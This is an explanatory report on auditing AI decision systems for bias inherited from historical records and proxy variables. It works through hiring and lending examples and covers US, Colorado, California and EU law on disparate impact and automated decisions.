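# Auditing AI systems for bias learned from historical data and correlated variables

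## How past inequity gets into a model through correlated variables

An audit of an AI system for bias examines whether the system disadvantages people of a particular race, sex, age or other legally protected group, and why. Auditors look at systems that help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a tenancy or extra medical care. Most of these systems are statistical models that developers build from records of earlier decisions and their results, and those records reflect the inequities of their time. Developers often delete race and sex from the data to keep the inequities out, but this rarely works because other items, such as postcode or college name, are correlated with race and sex.

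The problem is older than the current technology. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s. The school developed a program to help sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done so. A British medical journal remarked that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

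### Basic terms

Developers build a model from records called its *training data*. In hiring, each record holds *inputs*, the facts about an applicant that the model may use, and a *target label*, the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as "was hired". Training is a search for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label. The finished model turns a new applicant's inputs into a *score*, often an estimated probability, and the employer sets a *threshold*, the minimum score an applicant needs to go through.

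The choice of label can introduce bias before training starts. An employer who wants to predict which applicants will be good employees has no direct record of that quality and must choose a substitute. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who chooses "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and late trains will count against them however well they do the job. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes a health-care algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a guide to medical need.

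A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. A *proxy variable* is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, mentions ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, as well as a less obvious example, the length of a borrower's credit history, which can stand in for age. It is unsettled how close the connection must be for an input to count as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds no consensus among programmers and little consistency in American courts. Courts have called location and ancestry proxies for race but declined to say the same of certain hairstyles heavily associated with race.

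The technical literature takes much of its vocabulary from US discrimination law, which distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer turns women away because they are women. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, as when an employer requires every clerk to be 180 centimetres tall even though the job doesn't need the height. European law draws roughly the same line between direct and indirect discrimination.

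Proxies do not fit this scheme well. A model that receives no information on race but relies on a close stand-in for it applies a rule that is neutral only in form, and Sharma notes that one can argue this is disparate treatment. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) instead classify proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact. They define it as a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm. Intent is not required. When group membership predicts an outcome the firm seeks, the firm can discriminate by proxy while knowing only that the practice works.

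### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, where an estimate misses the truth in a consistent direction, while the general public uses it to mean unjust disadvantage. A model can have either kind of bias without the other.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias from societal bias by comparing three worlds: the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. Statistical bias is the gap between the world as it is and the data. It comes from unrepresentative samples (a lender learns who repays only from the people to whom it lent) and from faulty measurement. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it should and could be and the world as it is. Courts and developers usually measure crime by arrests, for example, so a group that the police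 arrest more readily looks more criminal than it is, which is a measurement error. Even perfect measurements of crime would still reflect unjust conditions, including past choices about what to define as a crime.

### Redundant encoding

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gives the standard account of how a model can discriminate even when it isn't given race or sex directly. The mechanism is *redundant encoding*, in which "membership in a protected class happens to be encoded in other data" (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius). Deleting the column that records the protected attribute therefore leaves another copy of the information spread across the other columns.

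*Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 computer science paper, already contained the idea. It lists redundant encoding among the ways to defeat "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring protected attributes. In its Facebook example, deleting a man's stated sex and the sex he is interested in hardly conceals that he is gay, because his friendships remain in the data. Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree had found in 2009 that the share of a man's Facebook friends who identified as gay men predicted his own orientation well.

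Many weak signals together can predict group membership as well as one strong signal. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and a set of yes-or-no inputs, each of which indicates the right group 60% of the time, and that the inputs are independent within each group. One input alone is not much better than a coin flip, but a majority vote of 25 is right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. This is the usual theoretical argument that more data means more redundant encoding.

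That argument depends heavily on the inputs being independent, however, and real inputs overlap. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested it on an American collection of health records covering more than 7.7 million patients. They estimated each patient's race from name and address, then added over 1,000 further inputs, among them insurance plans, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures. The additions provided little more information about race, and the estimates remained noisy. Other data reveal more. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models recovered patients' self-reported race from X-ray images almost perfectly, and a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than ZIP codes did. Auditors therefore need to measure how much the inputs reveal in each dataset. Even inputs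 that encode race imperfectly can do harm.

### A hiring example

An employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 500 applicants in each group are qualified. The town has two districts, North, where 80% of A live, and South, where 80% of B live. District is unrelated to qualification. In the past, the employer's managers hired 80% of the qualified A applicants, 40% of the qualified B applicants and nobody unqualified, regardless of district. New applicants have the same make-up as past ones.

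So the managers hired 400 people from A and 200 from B. The *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision, was 40% for A and 20% for B. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, which makes B's impact ratio 0.5.

The employer now has developers train a model on those past hires. They leave out the group, so that the only inputs are qualification and district. The qualified applicants in the training data look like this:

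| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400, of whom 320 hired | 100, of whom 80 hired |
| Group B | 100, of whom 40 hired | 400, of whom 160 hired |
| Both groups | 500, of whom 360 hired | 500, of whom 240 hired |
| Model's score | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Without a group column, the model can use only the combined row. Managers hired 360 of 500 qualified northerners, which gives a score of 0.72, and 240 of 500 qualified southerners, which gives 0.48. Unqualified applicants score zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the employer hires every qualified northerner and no southerners. It therefore hires 400 people from A and 100 from B, or 40% and 10% of each group's applicants. The impact ratio is 0.25, down from 0.5 under the managers, who knew which group each applicant belonged to.

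The managers hired 80% of qualified A applicants and 40% of qualified B applicants in each district, so once the group is known, district adds no information about hiring. District gets its weight in the model because it predicts hiring, and it does that only by predicting group, which is the kind of usefulness that Prince and Schwarcz have in mind. It predicts group only moderately well, since guessing A for every northerner and B for every southerner would be wrong one time in five.

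That imprecision narrows the gap between the two groups' scores. Qualified applicants score 0.67 on average in A and 0.53 in B. If the employer held a lottery and gave each applicant a chance equal to their score, it could expect to hire 336 people from A and 264 from B, an impact ratio of 0.79, which is much milder than the managers' own. The cut-off makes the result worse because it accepts everyone who scores 0.72 and rejects everyone who scores 0.48, including most of B. Lowering it to 0.45 would let every qualified applicant through and bring the ratio to 1, but an employer with a limited number of posts may not have that choice. If it had 600 to fill, as before, and picked the last 100 people by lot from the qualified southerners, it would hire on average 420 people from A and 180 from B, a ratio of 0.43, which is still below the managers'.

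Deleting the group column let some B applicants through. With that column as an input, the model would have scored qualified A applicants 0.8 and qualified B applicants 0.4, and the same cut-off would have admitted nobody from B. But the deletion also shifted some of the harm onto the 100 qualified A applicants who live in South. The managers would have hired 80 of them, and now they have no chance either.

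Finally, suppose the managers had hired 60% of the qualified applicants in each group. Then 300 of the 500 qualified people in each district would have got jobs, and the model would score every qualified applicant 0.6 and give district no weight. District would still predict an applicant's group correctly four times out of five. In this example, the proxy causes harm only in combination with *label bias*, a difference between groups in how well the target label reflects what the organisation wants to know.

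Experiments on real datasets give similar results. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, switched some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made proxies stronger or weaker, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation did less harm than the literature generally assumes, while proxies and label bias together could do far more. Group B in the hiring example is not underrepresented at all. The experiments are limited because the researchers had to treat each dataset's original labels as the truth, and some of those labels, such as records of reoffending, are open to doubt.

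### Wrong records and unequal circumstances

In the hiring example, the records are wrong about people because they mark B applicants who could have done the job as "not hired." But a quite different history can produce the same training data.

Suppose that the "qualified" column records only a certificate. The managers give every certificate holder a sound practical test and hire all who pass, whatever their group. In North 72% pass and in South 48%, because the training college in South has had no money for equipment for thirty years. Every label is now correct, but the developers receive the same data as before, with 360 of 500 hired in North and 240 of 500 in South. They would build the same model, and the employer would again select 40% of A and 10% of B.

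The training data can't distinguish the two histories, but information on group membership could help. With it, an auditor would find that the prejudiced managers hired southern A applicants at twice the rate of southern B applicants, whereas in the college example both groups of southerners did equally badly. Real cases are rarely this clear and often combine the two histories.

Redlining is the best-known historical case of unequal circumstances. *Fairness Through Awareness*, quoting the *Encyclopedia of Chicago*, defines it as "arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to specific neighborhoods", generally because the residents are people of colour or poor. Families who cannot borrow find it harder to buy a house or keep one in repair, and they have less to fall back on if they lose their income. Decades later, a bank that trains a model on repayment data may correctly find that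 people from such a district default more often. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank whose data contain nothing about skin colour, but whose model learns that residents of one postcode tend to default. The bank refuses them loans, and if the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals fall mainly on one group.

The same history can also enter a model through wrong records. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns of lending models trained on past loan decisions. The label in these models is whether a loan was approved, so each refusal of a creditworthy family counts as evidence against later applicants from the same neighborhood. An auditor told that a lender's data "reflect redlining" would need to ask which label the developers used.

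Barocas and Selbst (2015) made a similar division in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Some models discriminate because they are "not good enough", and others because they are "too good". They put proxy effects in the "too good" class, since the model accurately reflects the uneven distribution of a trait that employers want. Their example was Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation can make distance correlate with race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how relevant an input must be to justify using it, or how correlated with a protected group it must be to justify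 excluding it.

In the hiring example, district poses no such dilemma because it has no bearing on the work. A model can predict a biased label very accurately and still be poor at finding people who can do the job, so not every proxy should be classed as "too good".

Where the records are wrong, the remedy is to get better ones, either by choosing another label or by reassessing some of the people the managers turned away. The employer has its own reason to want this, because its model rejects 500 southerners who could do the work. But Barocas and Selbst warn in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that there is often no obvious way to rid historical data of past intentional discrimination.

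Where the records are accurate, changing them would make them false, and the employer would hire people who cannot yet do the job. Other measures make more sense. The employer could test applicants individually instead of judging them by their district's average, which in the college example would keep 240 capable southerners, 192 of them from B, from being rejected. It could train people after hiring them. Someone could buy the college its equipment. Or the employer could accept a less accurate model to narrow the gap, which is a decision about justice and law more than about statistics. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that societal bias may have no technical solution.

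### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's attempt to automate recruiting, which the company abandoned by early 2017, remains the standard example of redundant encoding in hiring. Public knowledge of the project comes mainly from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

In 2014 Amazon began building a tool to rate job candidates from one to five stars. It built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms in résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The tool lowered a résumé's score if it contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain",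 and also gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges.

The team edited the models so that these particular terms no longer counted. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory. The models also gave an advantage to résumés with verbs more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". Someone listing proxies for sex would probably think of women's colleges but would be very unlikely to think of a verb like "executed".

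Dastin does not say how much of the tool's bias came from Amazon's earlier recruiters undervaluing women and how much from few women applying, so the case does not fit neatly under either wrong records or unequal circumstances. The project ended partly because of sex bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

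## Setting the scope: which decision, which groups and which legal test

Every audit starts with choices about which decision to examine, whom to count, which groups to compare and which harm to measure. An auditor of Amazon's recruiting tool, for example, would first have had to choose between examining the tool's ratings and examining the recruiters' decisions. Auditors who choose differently can reach opposite findings about the same system.

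### The decision point

In most systems the model's scores only produce a shortlist, and a member of staff makes the final choice.

Auditors can correctly find different ratios for the same hiring process, depending on what they measure. Suppose the employer in the hiring example lowers its cut-off to 0.45. The shortlist now holds all 1,000 qualified applicants, 500 from each group, so its impact ratio is 1. But the employer has only 500 posts. Its recruiters work down the shortlist from the highest score and hire the 500 northerners, 400 from A and 100 from B. The impact ratio for the final decision is 0.25. The average scores are 0.34 for A and 0.26 for B, a ratio of 0.79.

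A single stage can also disadvantage a group that the final result favours. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test, and the agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The US Supreme Court held that the favourable final result was no defence, because the test had shut out the individuals who failed it. An auditor therefore needs figures for each stage as well as for the whole process.

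Companies that sell scores often argue that the decision belongs to their customers. SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords, made this argument when Mary Louis sued it. Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had paid her rent without fault for 16 years. The score did not properly count vouchers, through which a housing authority pays about 73% of the rent directly to the landlord. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reports that property managers relied on the scores without question, and that a federal judge rejected SafeRent's defence. The company settled for almost $2.3 million.

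How much the human step matters depends on what the reviewers do. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027, has a useful definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not default to it. An auditor can check part of this from logs. The model is in effect making the decisions if reviewers change only three recommendations in a thousand. If they change many, the auditor should look at whose recommendations they change.

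Laws also differ on how much a tool must influence a decision to be covered. Colorado's law covers any output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it, including by ranking or scoring people. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that California's privacy rules on automated decisions cover only technology that "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The ranked shortlist clearly meets Colorado's definition, but the employer's lawyers could dispute whether it meets California's.

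### Whom to count and whom to compare

The *population* is the set of people whose treatment the auditor measures. With the original cut-off of 0.5, 400 people from A and 100 from B reached the recruiters. Suppose the recruiters interviewed them all and hired half of each group. The impact ratio is 1 if the auditor counts only the people interviewed, but 0.25 if the auditor counts everyone who applied. Even a count of all applicants omits people who never saw the advertisement, and Colorado's law expressly excludes advertising.

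The auditor of a product that many employers use must also decide whether to pool the employers' data. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, all through one hiring platform. The researchers found that the platform's recommendations disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. Pooling gives a larger sample, but each employer still needs its own figures because its applicants and cut-off may be unusual.

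Groups can look equal when the auditor takes one attribute at a time. Suppose a different employer, with 2,000 applicants, hires as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Both groups | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 600 of 2,000 |

Groups A and B, men and women can all have a selection rate of 30% even when B women are half as likely to be selected as B men, and A men half as likely as A women. Only an *intersectional* comparison, which combines attributes, reveals these gaps. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools to compare combinations of sex and race. American courts have not always accepted such combinations. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal court refused to let Black women sue as a combined group.

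Each added attribute makes the groups smaller, and an auditor who tests twenty groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike. It is better to choose which combinations of attributes to test before seeing the results, based on the law and what is known about how those groups have been treated in that line of work.

The choice of comparison group can make a disparity disappear. Auditors usually compare each group with the one selected at the highest rate, but a defender of the system may insist on comparing only similar applicants. If that means equally qualified applicants, the employer's original cut-off still produces a disparity, because it admits 80% of qualified A applicants and 20% of qualified B applicants. The disparity disappears if the applicants must also live in the same district, because the employer hires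 every qualified northerner and no southerner. This second comparison treats district, the proxy, as a legitimate reason for the difference. An auditor should therefore justify each characteristic they hold constant.

### The harm

Rejection is the easiest harm to count, but people can also get a worse price, a smaller loan or a longer wait. The Student Borrower Protection Center accused Upstart, a company that uses AI in student lending, of charging a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, almost $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. An auditor who counted only approvals would miss such a difference. Colorado's definition of an "adverse outcome" includes materially worse prices or terms if they are likely to limit access.

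Who is harmed also varies. When a benefits office uses a model to choose claimants for fraud investigation, the harm falls on the people selected.

### Records

An audit of past decisions depends on records that the organisation began to keep before anyone asked for them:

- the inputs as the model received them, for rejected people as well as accepted ones;
- each score and rank, with the cut-off in force that day;
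- the version of the model, and the date and content of every change;
- what the reviewer saw, what they decided and why;
- the final outcome, including price and terms, and later results for the people accepted;
- group membership, or the information needed to estimate it, in a separate file that decision-makers cannot open.

Missing dates alone can make an audit's figures misleading. Suppose the employer used the 0.5 cut-off for the first half of the year and 0.45 for the second, with the same mix of applicants and enough posts for everyone who passed. Over the year it hired 450 people from A and 300 from B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The ratio was actually 0.25 before the change and 1 afterwards, so the full-year figure is wrong for both cut-offs.

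Colorado's law will require both the developer of a tool and the organisation using it to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to show compliance. The law mentions version identifiers and changelogs, but not scores or group membership, so an organisation could comply and still lack the data needed for a bias audit. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

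In July 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) proposed to end its demographic reports, including one that private employers with 100 or more employees had filed for decades. The proposal also covered related record-keeping (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). On 8 December the commission voted to drop the reporting requirement, according to the Associated Press (2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies*). The reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could not have replaced an employer's own selection records.

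### The three steps of a US disparate-impact case

The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company's high-school diploma and test-score requirements kept Black workers out of better jobs without measuring whether they could do the work. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, 2025).

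A Title VII case has three steps, which Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out:

1. *Disparity.* The plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disparate effect.
2. *Business justification.* The employer shows that the practice has a real connection to the job and that the business needs it.
3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

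In the original hiring example, the employer would probably lose at the justification step, because district has no bearing on the work. The college example, in which the managers had hired everyone who passed a sound practical test, is harder to decide. District predicts who can do the job there, so the employer has a plausible justification. The plaintiff could propose giving the practical test to every certificate holder. This would produce 336 hires from A and 264 from B, an impact ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.25, with no loss in the quality of recruits. The employer might answer that testing 1,000 people costs too much for the alternative to count as equally effective.

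Upstart and its independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, disagreed over whether the company should replace its lending model. The monitor found that the model used no proxies for race but approved Black applicants at lower rates, and it identified alternatives with smaller disparities. Upstart refused to adopt them because they predicted default and early repayment less accurately. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful" and believed a court would require the change. No court ruled on the matter, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a company must give up to reduce disparities.

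Plaintiffs can also struggle to name the practice that causes the disparity. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, points out that in a model with a hundred inputs, the disparity may come from their interaction rather than from any one of them. Title VII allows a plaintiff to treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Auditors therefore have a reason to measure the output of the whole model before looking for individual proxies.

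### The federal withdrawal and what remains

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and to review pending cases, and told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII's disparate-impact provisions still stand.

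In 2026, several departments went further and repealed their own disparate-impact rules, including the Education Department (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. These guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The EEOC's agenda includes their repeal, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027 (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). The commission sent its proposal to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

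The opinion also proposes a much weaker version of the three steps, which Knappenberger (2026) summarises in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the disparity. In the college example, the employer could blame the underfunded college. Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts.

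In lending, the change took effect on 21 July 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which had long recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025 and adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB's summary of *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, records that the CFPB expected lower compliance costs but had no data to quantify them, and accepted that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

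Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on 29 October.

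Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a maker of hiring software, is going ahead partly on that basis. Borrowers can ask a court to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently from the CFPB, although the Act protects lenders who relied on an official rule in good faith. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. State enforcement is also a practical risk. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts Attorney General, who had faulted it for not testing its models for disparate impact.

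### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters argue that a test of intent cannot deal with statistical models. Swisher notes that the Supreme Court's constitutional test for intent requires a decision-maker to act "because of" a rule's harm to a group, and that foreseeing the harm is not enough. In the hiring example, the developers removed the group column and nobody meant to harm group B, but the model rejected 400 qualified B applicants. Those applicants would have no claim under a law that covered only intentional discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights adds that the prospect of liability gives companies a reason to test models before using them.

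Critics reply that unequal results do not prove unfair treatment, and that the threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour long before a judge hears any justification. The executive order warns of "racial balancing" to avoid crippling liability. In the college example, the employer has an impact ratio of 0.79 even after testing everyone fairly, just under the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Hiring five more people from B would lift the ratio over that threshold. An employer who fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to hire those five because of their group than to pay experts to defend the test.

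Supporters answer that a disparity is only the first step in a case, and that an employer with a job-related practice wins unless there is an equally effective alternative. Hiring five people because of their group would itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion test because of its racial results, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. In a reply to the Justice Department that appears in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders say that the Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They criticise the department for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone.

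*Ricci* does not fully resolve the concern about incentives, because an employer can adjust its hiring quietly. But where the disparity comes from label bias, as in the original hiring example, the employer can remove it by dropping district, without looking at anyone's group, and will choose better applicants. The pressure towards quotas is strongest where a good practice is expensive to defend, so cheaper ways to prove that a test is sound would meet much of the critics' concern. The Justice Department's solution goes further. If a practice need only be convenient, an employer might defend using district by saying that northerners live closer to work, even if commuting had never affected anyone's performance.

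### California and Colorado

California Civil Rights Council rules in force since 1 October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. The rules cover tools that assist human decisions as well as tools that replace them. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. Employers do not have to test for bias, but courts may consider whether they did, how good and how recent the tests were, and what they did about the results. If an employer finds a disparity and ignores it, the test results may therefore be used as evidence against it.

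Colorado took a broader approach in its 2024 AI Act, which the press and lawyers called the country's first comprehensive AI law, but abandoned it before the Act took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026, the US Justice Department moved to join the case, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the Act.

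| | 2024 AI Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of users of a system | Not required |
| Reports of discrimination to the Attorney General | Required | Not required |
| Influence on the decision | "Substantial factor" | More than trivial, and affects the outcome |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation and a way to challenge it | Explanation within 30 days; correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |

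The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the new law removes important testing requirements and exempts many likely users. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies will keep testing anyway. Developers and users remain liable under existing discrimination law, courts will divide liability between them according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. A company that has tested its system will find it easier to show that the fault lies elsewhere. This prediction relies on incentives, which are a weaker guarantee of testing than a legal duty.

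Colorado's new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that xAI's lawsuit could delay it, while EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new duties, but people can still sue under older discrimination laws.

### The European Union

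EU discrimination law already applies to automated decisions. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Intent is not required. A rule is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the organisation must address alternatives when justifying its rule, whereas in a US case the plaintiff must identify an alternative.

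Which attributes are protected depends on the kind of decision. EU directives forbid racial discrimination in employment, housing and services, but their ban on age discrimination covers only work and training. An auditor of a lending model must therefore check national law to see whether age is protected.

The AI Act adds duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 10, developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. In the hiring example, developers carrying out these duties could uncover the prejudiced managers' decisions if they checked how the label was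 produced as well as whether the file was accurate. Article 4a permits some use of sensitive data to look for bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III of the Act, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties will apply to a system already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring model sold in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 10 for years, but its users would still be liable for indirect discrimination from the first day.

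Slow work on technical standards contributed to the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, but have not yet adopted it. Developers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, but only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Developers can use the draft as guidance, but auditors cannot treat conformity with it as proof of compliance with Article 10.

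## Getting data on group membership

An auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and many organisations don't have this data. In the hiring example, the developers deliberately deleted the group column. Other organisations never had one, often because a rule meant to prevent discrimination stops them from asking. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that US lenders are not allowed to ask applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans about their race, although mortgage lenders are. Not knowing an applicant's race makes it harder for a loan officer to act on it, but the missing data also makes it harder for the lender and its regulator to check whether the lending is fair.

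As a narrow exception to the ban, a lender may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that it will use the answer only to check compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Health plans can ask new members about their race, but not existing members.

### Asking people, linking records and using an intermediary

Self-report is the usual benchmark for the other methods. Its main weakness is non-response, which distorts the results if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose an employer selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.67. It asks about group membership only after announcing the results. Everyone selected replies, but only half of the rejected A applicants and a third of the rejected B applicants do. In the auditor's data,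 the selection rates are then 75% for A (600 of 800) and 67% for B (400 of 600), and the ratio is 0.89. It is better to ask when people apply, keep the answers from the decision-makers, and report response rates separately for selected and rejected applicants.

Official records can fill some of the gaps. The voter files of Florida and North Carolina, for example, include self-reported race. But voter files leave out people who haven't registered, and linking the files to the data being audited requires details that identify the same person in both. Kallus and colleagues warn that two datasets often share no such details.

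A trusted third party can hold the group data so that the organisation never sees it. The organisation sends its decisions to this intermediary, which returns only the selection rate for each group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes British government work from 2023 that favoured such arrangements. The intermediary still has to get the data, so non-response remains a problem, though people may answer more readily if their prospective employer cannot see the answer. The fourth option is to infer group membership from other information, usually names and addresses.

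### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

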